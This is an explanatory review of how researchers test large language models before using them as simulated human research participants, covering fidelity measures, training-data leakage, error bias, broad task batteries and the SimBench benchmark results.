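# Testing language models on broad task sets before using them in place of human research participants

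## Language models as stand-ins for human participants

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. A simulated participant is a large language model that a researcher prompts or trains to answer as a human research participant would. Researchers call a set of simulated participants a silicon sample. Psychologists, economists, political scientists and market researchers now give silicon samples the questionnaires and experiments they used to give people, and some report the results as findings about people.

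To justify that last step, the researcher has to know the model's fidelity, meaning how closely simulated answers match human answers on some stated measure. But she has little or no human data for the new question, the target task, which is usually why she is simulating answers. So before using the model, she scores it on a test battery, a fixed collection of tasks with known human results.

### How a simulation study runs

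The researcher begins the prompt with a persona, which is a description of a person. It can be a single line ("You are a libertarian") or a paragraph giving age, income and party. If it consists of one real person's earlier answers or interview, the result is a digital twin of that person. The researcher then adds the text that a human participant would read, which is a survey question or, in an experiment, one version of a scenario.

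The model then computes a probability for every possible continuation of the prompt, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can yield different answers on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw departs from the most likely answer. If there are only a few answer options, the researcher can skip the random draw and read the probabilities directly, as Aher, Arriaga and Kalai did in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022). The researcher repeats this for every persona and condition, often thousands of times, puts the answers into a table with one row per simulated participant, and runs the averages, regressions or significance tests that she would have run on human data.

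*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2023) repeats a 1986 survey question with GPT-4 in place of human participants. In the original survey, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues asked Canadians about a hardware store that raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm. About 82% called this unfair or very unfair. Horton and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same scenario with six political personas, from socialist to libertarian, and four new prices ($16, $20, $40 and $100), drawing 100 answers for each of the 24 combinations. The left-leaning personas always judged the $20 price unfair or very unfair, while the conservative and libertarian ones were more tolerant. Larger increases generally drew harsher ratings.

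All of that is plausible, but in about half of the 24 combinations, all 100 answers were the same. A hundred real socialists would probably not agree so completely, and a researcher who treats the answers as coming from 100 independent people will compute a margin of error that is far too small. In many simulation studies, the simulated answers vary less than human answers do, a problem called under-dispersion. The 1986 study also includes no information about its participants' politics, so the original human data cannot confirm the new finding, the split between left and right.

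### From GPT-3 to a commercial product

The term "silicon sample" comes from Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*. They took thousands of real participants in US political surveys, turned each one's demographic details into a short first-person backstory, and had GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, continue the text. Using real survey participants solves one problem. The internet text from which GPT-3 learned does not represent the population, so its unprompted answers have the wrong mix of people behind them. If *B* is a backstory and *V* a vote, then

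P(V) = Σ P(V | B) · P(B), summed over all backstories,

and the human survey supplies P(B), the mix of people. The model has to supply only P(V | B), how a person of a given kind votes. If it gets that wrong, no reweighting helps.

In one test by Argyle and colleagues, 2,873 people judged short lists of words describing Republicans or Democrats. They thought humans had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. The researchers asked for repeated evidence of fidelity across data sources, measures and groups, but set no numerical pass mark. That requirement is most of the argument for testing models on a broad set of tasks, though their evidence came only from US politics.

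Aher and colleagues moved from surveys to classic experiments, which they thought might be harder to simulate because people's actions sometimes contradict their survey answers. In Stanley Milgram's obedience study, 26 of 40 participants followed orders to give what they believed were electric shocks up to the maximum level. In the simulation, 75 of 100 participants did. Milgram's study was almost certainly described in the models' training data, so Aher and colleagues also wrote a new obedience scenario. Horton and colleagues then offered a rationale from economics. They proposed *Homo silicus* as a companion to *Homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of economic theory. *Homo silicus* is a model of a person, certainly wrong in places, that an economist can put in a situation to see what follows.

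By 2026 the method is common in research. Horton and colleagues, who have a financial interest in a company that makes simulation software, describe thousands of experiments across every social science. In *Frontiers in Making up People* (2026), Recht, a sceptic, counts hundreds of papers and several sought-after startups. The survey company Qualtrics sells a synthetic panel and is extending it from questionnaires to conversational formats, according to Forrester's *Qualtrics X4 2026 Highlights* (2026). Adoption across the industry is harder to measure. In Greenbook's *GRIT 2026 Insights Practice Report* (2026), a survey of market researchers, synthetic data and personas became a major theme for the first time. Of about 100 researchers at consumer brands, 14% named it among the topics they follow most closely, which indicates attention rather than adoption.

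Some pollsters refuse to replace human respondents with language models. Deane (2026), in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*, states that only real people answer the surveys of Pew, a large US polling organisation. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, reports that when Pew tested silicon samples, they estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

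### Piloting, forecasting and replacing

*Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) points out that whether a simulated participant needs to resemble a human at all depends on the claim being made. It helps to distinguish three uses.

Researchers can use a language model to pilot a study design. They try out wordings, look for instructions that participants might misread, and generate practice data to estimate how many people the real study needs. Horton and colleagues call this the most obvious use. The simulation doesn't need to match human behavior closely, because a human study follows and its results override the simulated ones. But if the simulation wrongly shows no effect, the researcher may drop a design that would have worked and never find out.

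A researcher can use a language model to forecast what a human study will find. The forecast must get the direction and rough size of the effect right, but the individual simulated participants need not resemble real people. Recht distinguishes forecasts from measurements because people can predict an election without talking to voters, and a forecast is eventually checked against an actual number. He considers language models excellent at forecasting, and cites new work by the economist Eva Vivalt in which the models predicted the results of randomised trials published in 2026 with surprising accuracy.

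**Replacing participants as evidence.** The simulated answers themselves support the conclusion, and no human study follows, so everything the researcher reports has to be right, including the spread of answers and the differences between groups. Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, rejects this use outright and argues that researchers must corroborate simulated answers with human data. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, accept it only if researchers combine simulated answers with a human sample and correct them statistically.

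Replacing human participants with language models could save money and time. A ten-minute survey of 1,000 people can cost tens of thousands of dollars, according to AM 920 The Answer's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*, whereas Horton and colleagues ran all their experiments in minutes for very little money. Hullman and colleagues list other uses that researchers hope for, such as reaching elites and small minorities who rarely answer surveys, running questionnaires too long for people to tolerate, and even polling people from the past. Models could also stand in for people in experiments that would endanger participants. Aher and colleagues give the example of testing what to say to someone who is suicidal, where a bad experimental condition could lead to deaths.

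These benefits are real if the model's answers are right. But apart from lower cost and greater speed, the hoped-for benefits mostly involve cases where human data are scarce or impossible to get, so nobody can check the simulation directly. The researcher must instead infer its accuracy from the model's performance on tasks that she can check.

### What it means to validate an instrument

Researchers validate an instrument by gathering evidence that its results mean what they think they mean, for a stated purpose and population. For example, psychologists validate a depression questionnaire by comparing its scores with clinicians' diagnoses. A questionnaire that works for adults may not work for children.

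A language model can give consistent results that don't match those of human participants. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) describes a study in which Steffen Jahn and colleagues repeated a survey on plant-based meat in three weekly waves, with 21 silicon samples and three human ones. The silicon samples became surprisingly good at reproducing their own earlier results, but not as good at reproducing the human results.

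Simulated answers change with the persona, the phrasing of the prompt, the order of the options and the response format, as *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* notes in its review of earlier studies. The instrument a researcher validates is therefore the combination of model, persona template, wording and settings, and changing the prompt creates a different instrument even if the model stays the same.

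### Three levels of agreement

Suppose eight people rate a product from 1 to 7. Four read a plain description, and four read one that mentions recyclable packaging. The numbers below are invented, and each simulation has one simulated participant for each person.

| Person | Description | Human | Simulation A | Simulation B | Simulation C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | plain | 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
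| Ben | plain | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Cara | plain | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Dev | plain | 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Eli | recyclable | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Fay | recyclable | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Gus | recyclable | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Hana | recyclable | 6 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| **Effect of packaging** | | **+1** | **+1** | **+1** | **0** |
| **Average error per person** | | | **3** | **1.5** | **0.5** |

*Individual-level agreement* means the model predicts a particular person's answers. *Distribution-level agreement* means the simulated answers as a whole have the same spread and shape as the population's. *Effect-level agreement* means the simulated experiment produces the same difference between conditions as the human one.

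Simulation A contains exactly the human answers but assigns them to the wrong people, so it matches the distribution and the packaging effect but fails completely on individuals. Simulation B gives everyone the average for their condition, which preserves the effect but removes the spread of answers within each condition. Simulation C comes within one point of every person's answer and ranks people correctly within each condition, but it shows no packaging effect because its small errors are too high in one condition and too low in the other. B would be more useful to a company deciding about packaging, and C to one that wants to know which customers to approach.

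Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) use the same shuffling argument in *Item-Mean Surrogates*. They also found that, of 52 empirical papers that used simulated answers, 35 compared only averages with human data, 11 also looked at distributions, and 6 compared predictions with each participant's own answers over several questions.

### Baseline and human ceiling

A fidelity score means little without a baseline, the score of a trivial method to compare it with. In the toy example, the baseline is an average error of 1.5 points, which Simulation B achieves although it uses no information about any individual. For individual answers, a natural baseline is the average human answer to each question. For distributions it might be random answering, and for effects a prediction of no effect.

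Ahn and colleagues took four public datasets of simulated answers and compared the language model's predictions with a simple baseline, the average answer of the other participants to the same question. The average did better in all four, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on scales from 0 to 100. This baseline has an advantage because it uses human answers to the same question, which a researcher with a new question doesn't have. Still, when a model does worse than the baseline, the comparison doesn't show that its personas add much information about individuals.

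The human ceiling is the best score a model can be expected to reach, given that people are not perfectly consistent. Asked the same question two weeks later, some will answer differently. Many studies therefore divide the model's accuracy by the human retest accuracy. For example, if people match 80 of their own 100 earlier answers and the model matches 68, the model scores 68/80, or 85%. Hullman and colleagues cite a real case in which digital twins built from interviews scored 85% on the General Social Survey, a long-running US questionnaire.

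Much of the 85% score comes from predicting common answers, so it does not mean that the model reproduces 85% of the person. Ahn and colleagues tested another set of digital twins. After they subtracted each question's average from the answers, the twins accounted for 5.28% of the remaining variation between people. The highest achievable share, estimated from repeated answers, was 61.2%, so the twins reached about 9% of what was possible. The two results come from different data and measures, and I would not expect exactly the same gap if both used the same ones.

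The ceiling also depends on what the human participants were asked to do. *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a study by PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive in which simulated consumers reached roughly 90% of human survey reliability over 57 product surveys. The human participants rated hypothetical purchases, so a company can infer little from the figure about what people will buy.

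### Why a high exam score is no substitute

Developers usually compare language models on capability benchmarks, which are collections of questions in mathematics, science, law or programming, scored against a key of correct answers. Simulated participants should instead answer as people do. If 40% of people get a question wrong, 40% of simulated participants should too, preferably with the same wrong answers. Many questions that social scientists ask, such as whether a price is fair, have no answer key.

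Aher and colleagues use the sentence "The old man the boat" to illustrate the difference between testing a model's capability and simulating people. The sentence is grammatical ("man" is the verb) but looks like a mistake on first reading. In a capability test, the model has to classify such sentences correctly. In their simulation, it has to give the answer a named participant, Ms. Olson, gave when asked whether such a sentence was grammatical, and an accurate simulation will often give an incorrect answer. The same distinction applies to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other either accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. A responder who wants only money should accept any positive offer, but people regularly reject low ones, so a model that always accepted would simulate them poorly.

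More capable models sometimes simulate people better. In the ultimatum game, the smaller models that Aher and colleagues tried accepted fair and unfair offers at about the same rate, while the largest one came close to the human pattern. On general-knowledge questions, however, the more capable models were less like people. People asked to estimate obscure quantities give scattered answers, but with ChatGPT and GPT-4 the middle half of the simulated answers were all exactly right. For example, most simulated participants correctly gave the melting point of aluminium as 660 degrees Celsius. Aher and colleagues call this hyper-accuracy distortion and suspect that it comes from training models to be truthful, which is useful in an assistant but makes simulated participants less realistic.

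## Why agreement on one task does not carry over to the next

A model can closely match people's behavior in the ultimatum game but differ greatly from them on general-knowledge questions, so a good result on one task is weak evidence about another. Many simulation studies still rely on such evidence. Researchers show that simulated answers resemble human answers in one setting, then use or recommend the model in settings that have no human data. Hullman and colleagues call this approach "validate-then-simulate", a term they take from Kozlowski and Evans.

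### From a trust game to human trust

In a trust game, one player receives some money and decides how much of it to send to a stranger. The experimenter multiplies that amount, usually by three, and the stranger decides how much to send back. In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) had language models play such games and found that the models, especially GPT-4, behaved much as people do. They concluded that simulating human trust is feasible, and that their result is a step toward simulating human interactions and the social institutions that depend on trust.

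A match between a language model and people in one type of trust game is limited evidence that the model will match people in other situations involving trust. Whether a patient trusts a doctor, or a saver a bank, depends on reputation, past dealings and how much there is to lose, and a short game between strangers contains little of this. Even within the game, the match was incomplete. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* that GPT-4 tended to be more trusting than people and, unlike them, obeyed simple instructions such as "you need to trust the other player".

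Brand and colleagues asked GPT models what simulated shoppers would buy and pay, and obtained realistic amounts and demand that generally fell as the price rose. According to Hullman and colleagues, they took this as a sign that the model could substitute for people in research on consumer preferences. But falling demand is a minimal test, since any economics textbook describes it. Brand and colleagues also tried product categories and features that were not yet on sale, such as unusual toothpaste flavours. Predictions would presumably be more useful for these, because companies already know what people will pay for common flavours. Anthis and colleagues report that the simulations did poorly on the new products, even after extra training on survey answers about common flavours.

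One group of researchers suggests only that a model will still work if the number of players or rounds changes. The developers of Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments, go much further and claim that it can simulate behavior in any experiment that can be described in words. *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (2026) lists many encouraging results on fairness, reciprocity, altruism and risk, but they come from relatively simple experiments, and it remains unclear how well models capture behavior in more complex ones.

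### The argument for breadth

The case for testing a model on many tasks has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model's fidelity varies from task to task.
2. The researcher has little or no human data for the target task, so she can't measure fidelity there.
3. A test result is evidence only about the population of tasks from which the tested ones came.
4. So the tested tasks must sample a space of tasks that includes the target.

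How closely language models match human behavior varies even between games that look alike. In the 11–20 money request game, two players each ask for between 11 and 20 points. Each receives that amount, and a player who asks for exactly one point less than the other gets 20 extra. People's choices are widely spread, with a median of 17. Gao and colleagues, whose study Anthis and colleagues review, found that language models almost always chose 19 or 20. A researcher who had seen only the good results from the ultimatum game would not have expected this. Models' fidelity is similarly uneven across the 20 datasets in SimBench.

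People who can do one sum can usually do a similar one, so it is often reasonable to guess from a human participant's performance on one task how they will do on another. *Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024), a statistical framework for economists who use these models, collects cases where such guesses fail. One model could reliably compute (9/5)x + 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but not (7/5)x + 31. Current models have no trouble with sums like these, but the example shows that a model can succeed at a task because the task is familiar. Another model learned from turn-by-turn directions for 12.6 million New York taxi rides and predicted the next turn very accurately, but when researchers reconstructed the street map implied by its predictions, it looked nothing like Manhattan. Similarly, a model might predict answers to well-known survey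 questions without having learned whatever makes people answer as they do.

The prompt can also produce a misleading match. Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, give the example of a dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. Suppose people with $20 to divide give away between $6 and $9. A researcher who tries enough prompts may find "you randomly offer between $6 and $9", which reproduces the human answers perfectly but makes no sense if there is only $5 to divide. The prompt "you are self-interested but fair" could work for both amounts. Both prompts would pass if the researcher tested them on half of the $20 data and checked them on the other half, so telling them apart requires data from a different game.

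Manning and Horton wrote ten prompts, from "You always pick 11" to "You always pick 20", and mixed them in whatever proportions best matched human choices in the 11–20 game. The mixture fitted those choices perfectly. On two variants of the game, it matched human choices less closely than the same model with no special instructions.

Researchers need to sample tasks as much as they need to sample people. A poll of Ohio voters, however large, is evidence only about Ohio. Hullman and colleagues point to an old argument in psychology that researchers should treat the materials in an experiment as a sample, because they want conclusions that hold for new materials of the same type as well as for new people.

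Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a model's fidelity score, out of 100, has a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks, and that measuring it on one task with 100 people adds a sampling error of 5 points. The researcher can afford 2,500 people. If they all do the same task, the sampling error falls to 1 point, but her standard error for the model's average fidelity is still

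√(20² + 1²) ≈ 20 points,

because she may have picked an unusually easy or hard task. If she instead spreads the people over 25 randomly chosen tasks, 100 to each, the standard error is

√((20² + 5²) / 25) ≈ 4 points.

Manning and Horton derive the general version of this result. Once each task has a few human answers, precision depends mainly on the number of tasks.

### Two conditions for using simulated answers as they are

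Ludwig and colleagues work out two conditions that must hold for a researcher to safely use simulated answers directly in her analysis in place of human ones. Hullman and colleagues apply these results to simulated participants.

Leakage, the presence of test questions or their published results in the model's training data, inflates the test score if the tested scenarios are more likely to be in that data than the scenarios the researcher cares about. Suppose 100 of 1,000 possible experiments are famous and appear in the training data. If the model matches the human result in 90% of the famous experiments and 50% of the rest, its true average is 54%, but a researcher who tests it on 20 famous experiments will get a score of around 90%. Ludwig and colleagues express the problem as the increase in the probability that a scenario is in the training data, given that the researcher chose it for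 her test. In this example, the probability rises from 10% to 100%.

Most developers don't disclose their training data, but researchers can look for traces of it. Ludwig and colleagues sampled 10,000 bills introduced in the US Congress between 1973 and 2016, gave GPT-4o the first half of each official description, and asked it to write the rest. It completed 344 of them word for word. When told to ignore anything it knew from after a bill's introduction, it still completed 330. With financial headlines from 2019, the same kind of instruction raised the number of exact completions from 60 to 73. These counts probably understate the leakage, since a model can benefit from a text without being able to recite it. Famous psychology experiments have surely left far more traces on the internet than the average bill.

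To rule out leakage, a researcher can use a model whose developers published its weights (the numbers set by training) before the test material existed. She can also use confidential test material that she is sure never became public.

Even a model with no leakage makes mistakes. Some leave the estimated quantity unchanged, but even small mistakes can ruin an estimate if they differ between the groups that the researcher is comparing. Suppose she wants to know how much supporters of two parties differ in their view of a policy, on a scale from 1 to 7. The two groups are the same size, and the numbers are invented.

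| | Human average | Model's error | Simulated average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | 4.2 | +0.5 | 4.7 |
| Party B | 3.8 | −0.5 | 3.3 |
| Both parties together | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| **Difference between parties** | **0.4** | **+1.0** | **1.4** |

If two parties of equal size give a policy average ratings of 4.2 (party A) and 3.8 (party B), and a simulation estimates 4.7 and 3.3, the errors cancel and the simulated overall average is correct. But the simulated difference between the parties is 1.4, more than three times the true difference of 0.4. If the errors ran the other way, the simulated averages would be 3.7 and 4.3, and the researcher would report that party B liked the policy more.

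In a regression of the answers on party, with *Z* = 1 for party A and *Z* = 0 for party B, and ε for the model's error, the bias in the estimated difference is

Cov(Z, ε) / Var(Z) = 0.25 / 0.25 = 1.0.

The bias in the party difference depends on how the model's errors vary with party, and the overall size of those errors can be a poor guide to it. A model that rated the policy two points too high for everyone would be much less accurate, but it would get the party difference exactly right. Simulating more people does not remove the bias, because it only narrows the margin of error around the wrong number.

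Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, show that labels most people would consider good can still produce badly wrong estimates. They study a related problem, in which a language model labels documents (for example, whether a post contains hate speech) and the researcher then relates the labels to characteristics of the writers. In their simulated example, 90% of the labels were correct, but the estimate was off by roughly 30%, by Hullman and colleagues' reading. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in only about 40 of 100 repetitions, when they should have contained it in about 95. Egami and colleagues add that effects in social science are usually small, so even a low error rate can overturn a conclusion.

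The choice of model and prompt can matter just as much. Ludwig and colleagues had five OpenAI models label financial headlines as good, bad or neutral news for a company, using nine prompts with each, and then related the labels to later stock returns. The estimated relationship varied in size and even in direction across combinations of model and prompt. A researcher cannot know which combination to trust without some correct labels to compare against.

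Ludwig and colleagues prove that even a model whose errors are always small is not safe for every analysis a researcher might run. Limiting the size of the errors also limits the bias, but errors within that limit can still follow a pattern that distorts the estimate. Only a model that reproduced the human measurement exactly would be safe for every purpose. Hullman and colleagues observe that a researcher who could be confident of meeting this condition would no longer need the simulation. A researcher who has at least some human answers to the target task can estimate the errors and correct for them.

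A test battery can show how often the model's errors have been harmful on comparable tasks, but not that they will be harmless on the target task. To do this, it must score the quantity the researcher intends to estimate. If she is interested in party differences, she should compare simulated and human party differences on many past questions. She would learn very little from a high score for predicting overall averages, as the table shows.

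### Sampling from a defined family of scenarios

Manning and Horton found a way to measure predictive accuracy even when leakage is possible. They first defined every scenario they wanted to make claims about. Starting from the 11–20 game, they varied six features, including the range of allowed numbers, the size of the bonus and the rule for winning it. Some of the games reward a player for undercutting the opponent, and others reward both players for choosing the same number. The combinations produced 883,320 games.

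They drew 1,500 of these games at random and recruited 4,500 people to play one game each. Their prompts told GPT-4o to reason about the opponent to varying depths. They had tuned these prompts on fewer than 200 human choices from a 2012 experiment with the original game, months before the new family of games existed, so none of the 1,500 games could influence the prompts. In the average game, the tuned simulation gave 1.54 times as much probability to the choices people made as GPT-4o did without special instructions, and 1.38 times as much as the standard game-theoretic prediction did.

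Random sampling keeps leakage from biasing the estimate because the researcher no longer favours famous scenarios. In the example of the 1,000 experiments, about 10% of a random sample would be famous, as in the full set, and the expected score would be the correct 54%. Very few of Manning and Horton's games can have been in any training data, but their estimate would be valid even if some were.

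The guarantee covers only the average over those 883,320 games. It doesn't extend to bargaining, let alone to opinion surveys, and it doesn't establish how well the simulation predicts any particular game. It also only compares the simulation with an untuned model, and a simulation can beat that model while remaining some distance from human behavior. Outside economic games, defining the family of tasks will often be the hard part. Nobody can list every question a pollster might ask about immigration, but a researcher could list the combinations of policies, wordings and groups she plans to cover, and sample from those.

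### How few studies have tested new scenarios

Anthis and colleagues reviewed 53 studies, published or posted by the end of May 2025, that compared language models with human participants. Only three tested the models on data from after the model's training, or on data that researchers had not yet collected or made public. One was the toothpaste study. In another, Kozlowski and colleagues used a version of GPT-3 whose training data ended in October 2019 to simulate liberals and conservatives during the COVID-19 pandemic. The simulated partisans took the same sides on masks, lockdowns and vaccine mandates as real ones later did. The third study, by Hewitt and colleagues, included unpublished experiments.

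Hewitt and colleagues' study was also the only one to compare the model's predictions of new results with human forecasts of the same results. Without such a comparison, it's hard to judge how impressive a model's accuracy is, because an ordinary person would guess the results of many experiments.

The reviewers think they found most of the relevant papers but probably not all, and some later work, including Manning and Horton's, uses new scenarios. Still, Hullman and colleagues wrote in 2026 that tests on new scenarios and explicit checks for leakage are both rare.

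### Objections to broad testing

One objection to broad testing is that a few tasks close to the target would be more informative than a wide assortment. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (Madden, 2025) calls a single all-purpose simulated human "likely a mirage". A model tuned to answer political surveys may be a poor model of cognitive biases, so Madden wants separate approaches for separate domains. Similarly, Manning and Horton validate their prompts on related games rather than on everything available.

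If the target is a survey about immigration, ten other political surveys are a better test than a hundred economic games. But it's hard to know in advance which tasks are similar enough. Manning and Horton ran the 11–20 game with new participants and the numbers 1 to 10, keeping the strategic structure the same. The most common choice was 8, whereas the earlier results would have suggested 7. In two of the three games that allowed the comparison, their simulation predicted the new choices better than the old human data did. If human data from a nearly identical game can mislead, a researcher shouldn't rely heavily on one or two close matches. She needs a range of tasks within the domain that vary enough in wording, population and stakes to cover the ways her target might differ.

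An average score can also hide a low score on the task that matters. If the model averages 70 across the researcher's 25 tasks, she knows this average to within about 4 points, but scores for individual tasks still have a standard deviation of 20, so a score of 40 on her target task wouldn't be very surprising. A battery should therefore include a separate score for each task, and the researcher should check whether the tasks with the lowest scores have something in common with her target. Testing on a single task wouldn't solve the problem, because she couldn't see how much scores vary. Anthis and colleagues add that averages can overstate how well a model predicts if most results are easy to guess. They would like separate scores for the results that people find hard to predict, because researchers can learn the most from these.

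Once a public battery's questions and human answers are online, developers may also train on them, deliberately or not. Researchers can leak a battery by testing models on it. Ludwig and colleagues cite an estimate that users may have passed 263 benchmarks to OpenAI by running them through its products. Drawing questions at random from a leaked battery doesn't help, because the model may have trained on those questions but not on the target task, which is outside the battery and hasn't leaked. Maintainers have to keep some tasks private or keep adding new ones, and each new task requires new human data. If the subject allows it, a large family of computer-generated scenarios is easier to refresh.

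Results also go out of date because commercial models change. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that companies update their models, sometimes without announcing it, and eventually withdraw them. When OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023, scores on a test of recognising prime numbers shifted by as much as 60%. A battery result for a commercial model therefore applies reliably only to the model as it was when the researcher tested it. This is a good reason to rerun the battery before each study, which costs little because the human answers already exist. She can also download a model with public weights and keep a copy, and Michaelov and colleagues recommend recording the model along with the software and hardware. Such a model may imitate people less closely, since several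 studies have found that the largest commercial models do this best.

Finally, the human results in a battery are unreliable. Many well-known findings in psychology have failed to replicate, often because the original samples were small, and Hullman and colleagues found that few validation studies take this into account. A model whose output differs from a published result may be closer to the truth than the result is. Testing on many tasks helps if the errors in the human data are random. Manning and Horton had only about three people per game, too few to describe how people play any one game, but the noise largely averaged out across 1,500 games. Testing on many tasks doesn't help with errors that all the human studies share. Journals prefer striking results, so a battery of published experiments tends to contain exaggerated effects, and a model that has learned the same exaggerations from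 the same journals will score well on it. Large replications and preregistered studies, in which researchers commit to a design and analysis before collecting data, make a better benchmark, even if there are fewer of them.

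## Predicting group answers across 20 datasets with SimBench

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) puts 20 existing datasets of human answers into one format and scores 45 language models on them. It tests distribution-level agreement by asking models to predict what share of a group chose each option on a question. Almost any question with fixed answer options fits this format, so SimBench can use a single score across opinion surveys, gambles, personality tests and jokes.

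### How the researchers built the battery

Hu and colleagues searched public archives of research data and traced influential papers back to their sources. They wanted datasets with many participants, a licence that permits redistribution, and self-contained questions with a fixed set of answers. They preferred data that nobody had used to test simulations before, but included a few familiar ones, such as OpinionQA, which consists of Pew's surveys of Americans.

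SimBench excludes many well-known surveys, including the General Social Survey, because of their licences. It also leaves out Project Implicit, which measures reaction times, and the Many Labs projects, which repeated psychology experiments in many laboratories, because their experimental conditions were too complex for its format. Without the Many Labs projects, SimBench does not measure effect-level agreement.

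People in the 20 datasets made decisions, described themselves, judged something put in front of them, or solved problems. Some examples:

- In Choices13k, people choose between two gambling machines. One pays $26 with a probability of 95% and otherwise takes $1. The other pays $21 with a probability of 95% and otherwise $23. The first machine pays $3.55 more on average, but it can lose money.
- In DICES, people read a conversation with a chatbot and decide whether its last reply is unsafe. In one conversation the user says they are fine, and the chatbot replies that they don't have to talk to it. The options are yes, no and unsure.
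- In a general-knowledge test, people say whether Emily Dickinson is an example of a famous poet.

The researchers gave every answer option a letter and made small changes to datasets that didn't fit this format. For example, they grouped joke ratings on a scale from −10 to 10 into five bands. They then calculated the share of people who chose each option. This produced almost 11 million combinations of a question and a group, too many to run in practice, so they drew two test sets from them. SimBenchPop has 7,167 cases, at most 500 from each dataset, and pairs each question with the whole population of its dataset. SimBenchGrouped has 6,343 cases from five large surveys, and each case concerns people who share one characteristic, such as an age bracket or a religion.

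The researchers get a model's answer in one of two ways, depending on its training. For a base model, which has only learned to predict text, they read off the probability of each option's letter. An instruction-tuned model is trained further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. The researchers tell this kind of model that it is a group of people, such as workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (a website that pays for small online tasks), and ask what percentage of the group would choose each option.

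Most simulation studies instead collect one answer from each persona. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compares this method with asking a model for the whole distribution of answers, using data from the General Social Survey. It measures the gap between two distributions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when they are identical. The gap was 0.011 to 0.023 when the models stated a whole distribution and 0.056 to 0.090 when they gave single answers. A good SimBench score may therefore overstate how well a model will perform if a researcher uses it persona by persona.

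### Total variation distance and the SimBench score

The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is half the sum of the absolute differences between them:

TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(k) − Q(k)|, summed over all answer options k.

The distance equals the share of people who would have to change their answer to turn one distribution into the other. If 70% of people say yes and 30% say no, and a model predicts 75% and 25%, the distance is ½ (0.05 + 0.05) = 0.05.

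The baseline is the uniform distribution U, which gives every option the same share. With P for the human answers and Q for the model's prediction, the score is

S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U)).

A prediction scores 100 if it matches the human answers perfectly and 0 if it is as far from them as the uniform guess is. In the 70/30 example, the uniform guess is 50/50, which is a distance of 0.20 from the human answers.

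| Model's prediction | Distance from 70/30 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 75/25 | 0.05 | 75 |
| 50/50 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 90/10 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 95/5 | 0.25 | −25 |

A model that predicts 90/10 has the right majority, but it scores no better than a guess of 50/50.

This formula fails when people split evenly between the options, because it divides by zero. The released score instead divides each distance by the uniform guess's average distance over the whole dataset. If that average is 0.30, the 75/25 prediction scores 83 and the 95/5 prediction scores 17. If the average is 0.10, they score 50 and −150. The same errors lower the score far more in a dataset where people tend to split evenly, which matters when comparing scores between datasets.

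SimBench also has no human ceiling. About 17 people answered each question in Choices13k. If a population splits evenly, a sample of 17 people will differ from that split by about 10 percentage points on average, so even a model that predicted the population perfectly would score well below the maximum.

### What 45 models scored

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had the highest score, 40.80. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 both scored about 34.5. Most of the 45 models scored below 20. Ten scored below zero, which means they did worse than a uniform guess, which assumes that equal numbers of people chose each option. The average distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet's predictions and the human answers was 0.19, so about 19 in 100 people would have to change their answers to match the predictions. The average distance for the uniform guess was 0.35.

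Models with more parameters, also called weights, generally scored higher. Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 scored −0.15 with 8 billion parameters, 16.56 with 70 billion and 28.40 with 405 billion, a gain of about five points for each doubling in size. But Google's Gemma 3 scored about the same with 27 billion parameters as with 12 billion, and the base version of Llama 3.1 did slightly worse with 70 billion than with 8 billion.

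Longer reasoning before the answer made almost no difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 40.80 to 39.46 when allowed up to 4,000 tokens (pieces of words) of reasoning first, and OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 27.77 to 28.99 at a higher reasoning setting. Asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step lowered its score by 1.4 points. Hu and colleagues suspect that deliberation makes the predictions too rational, since people often answer by rule of thumb. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) reports that step-by-step reasoning concentrated simulated survey answers on a few options.

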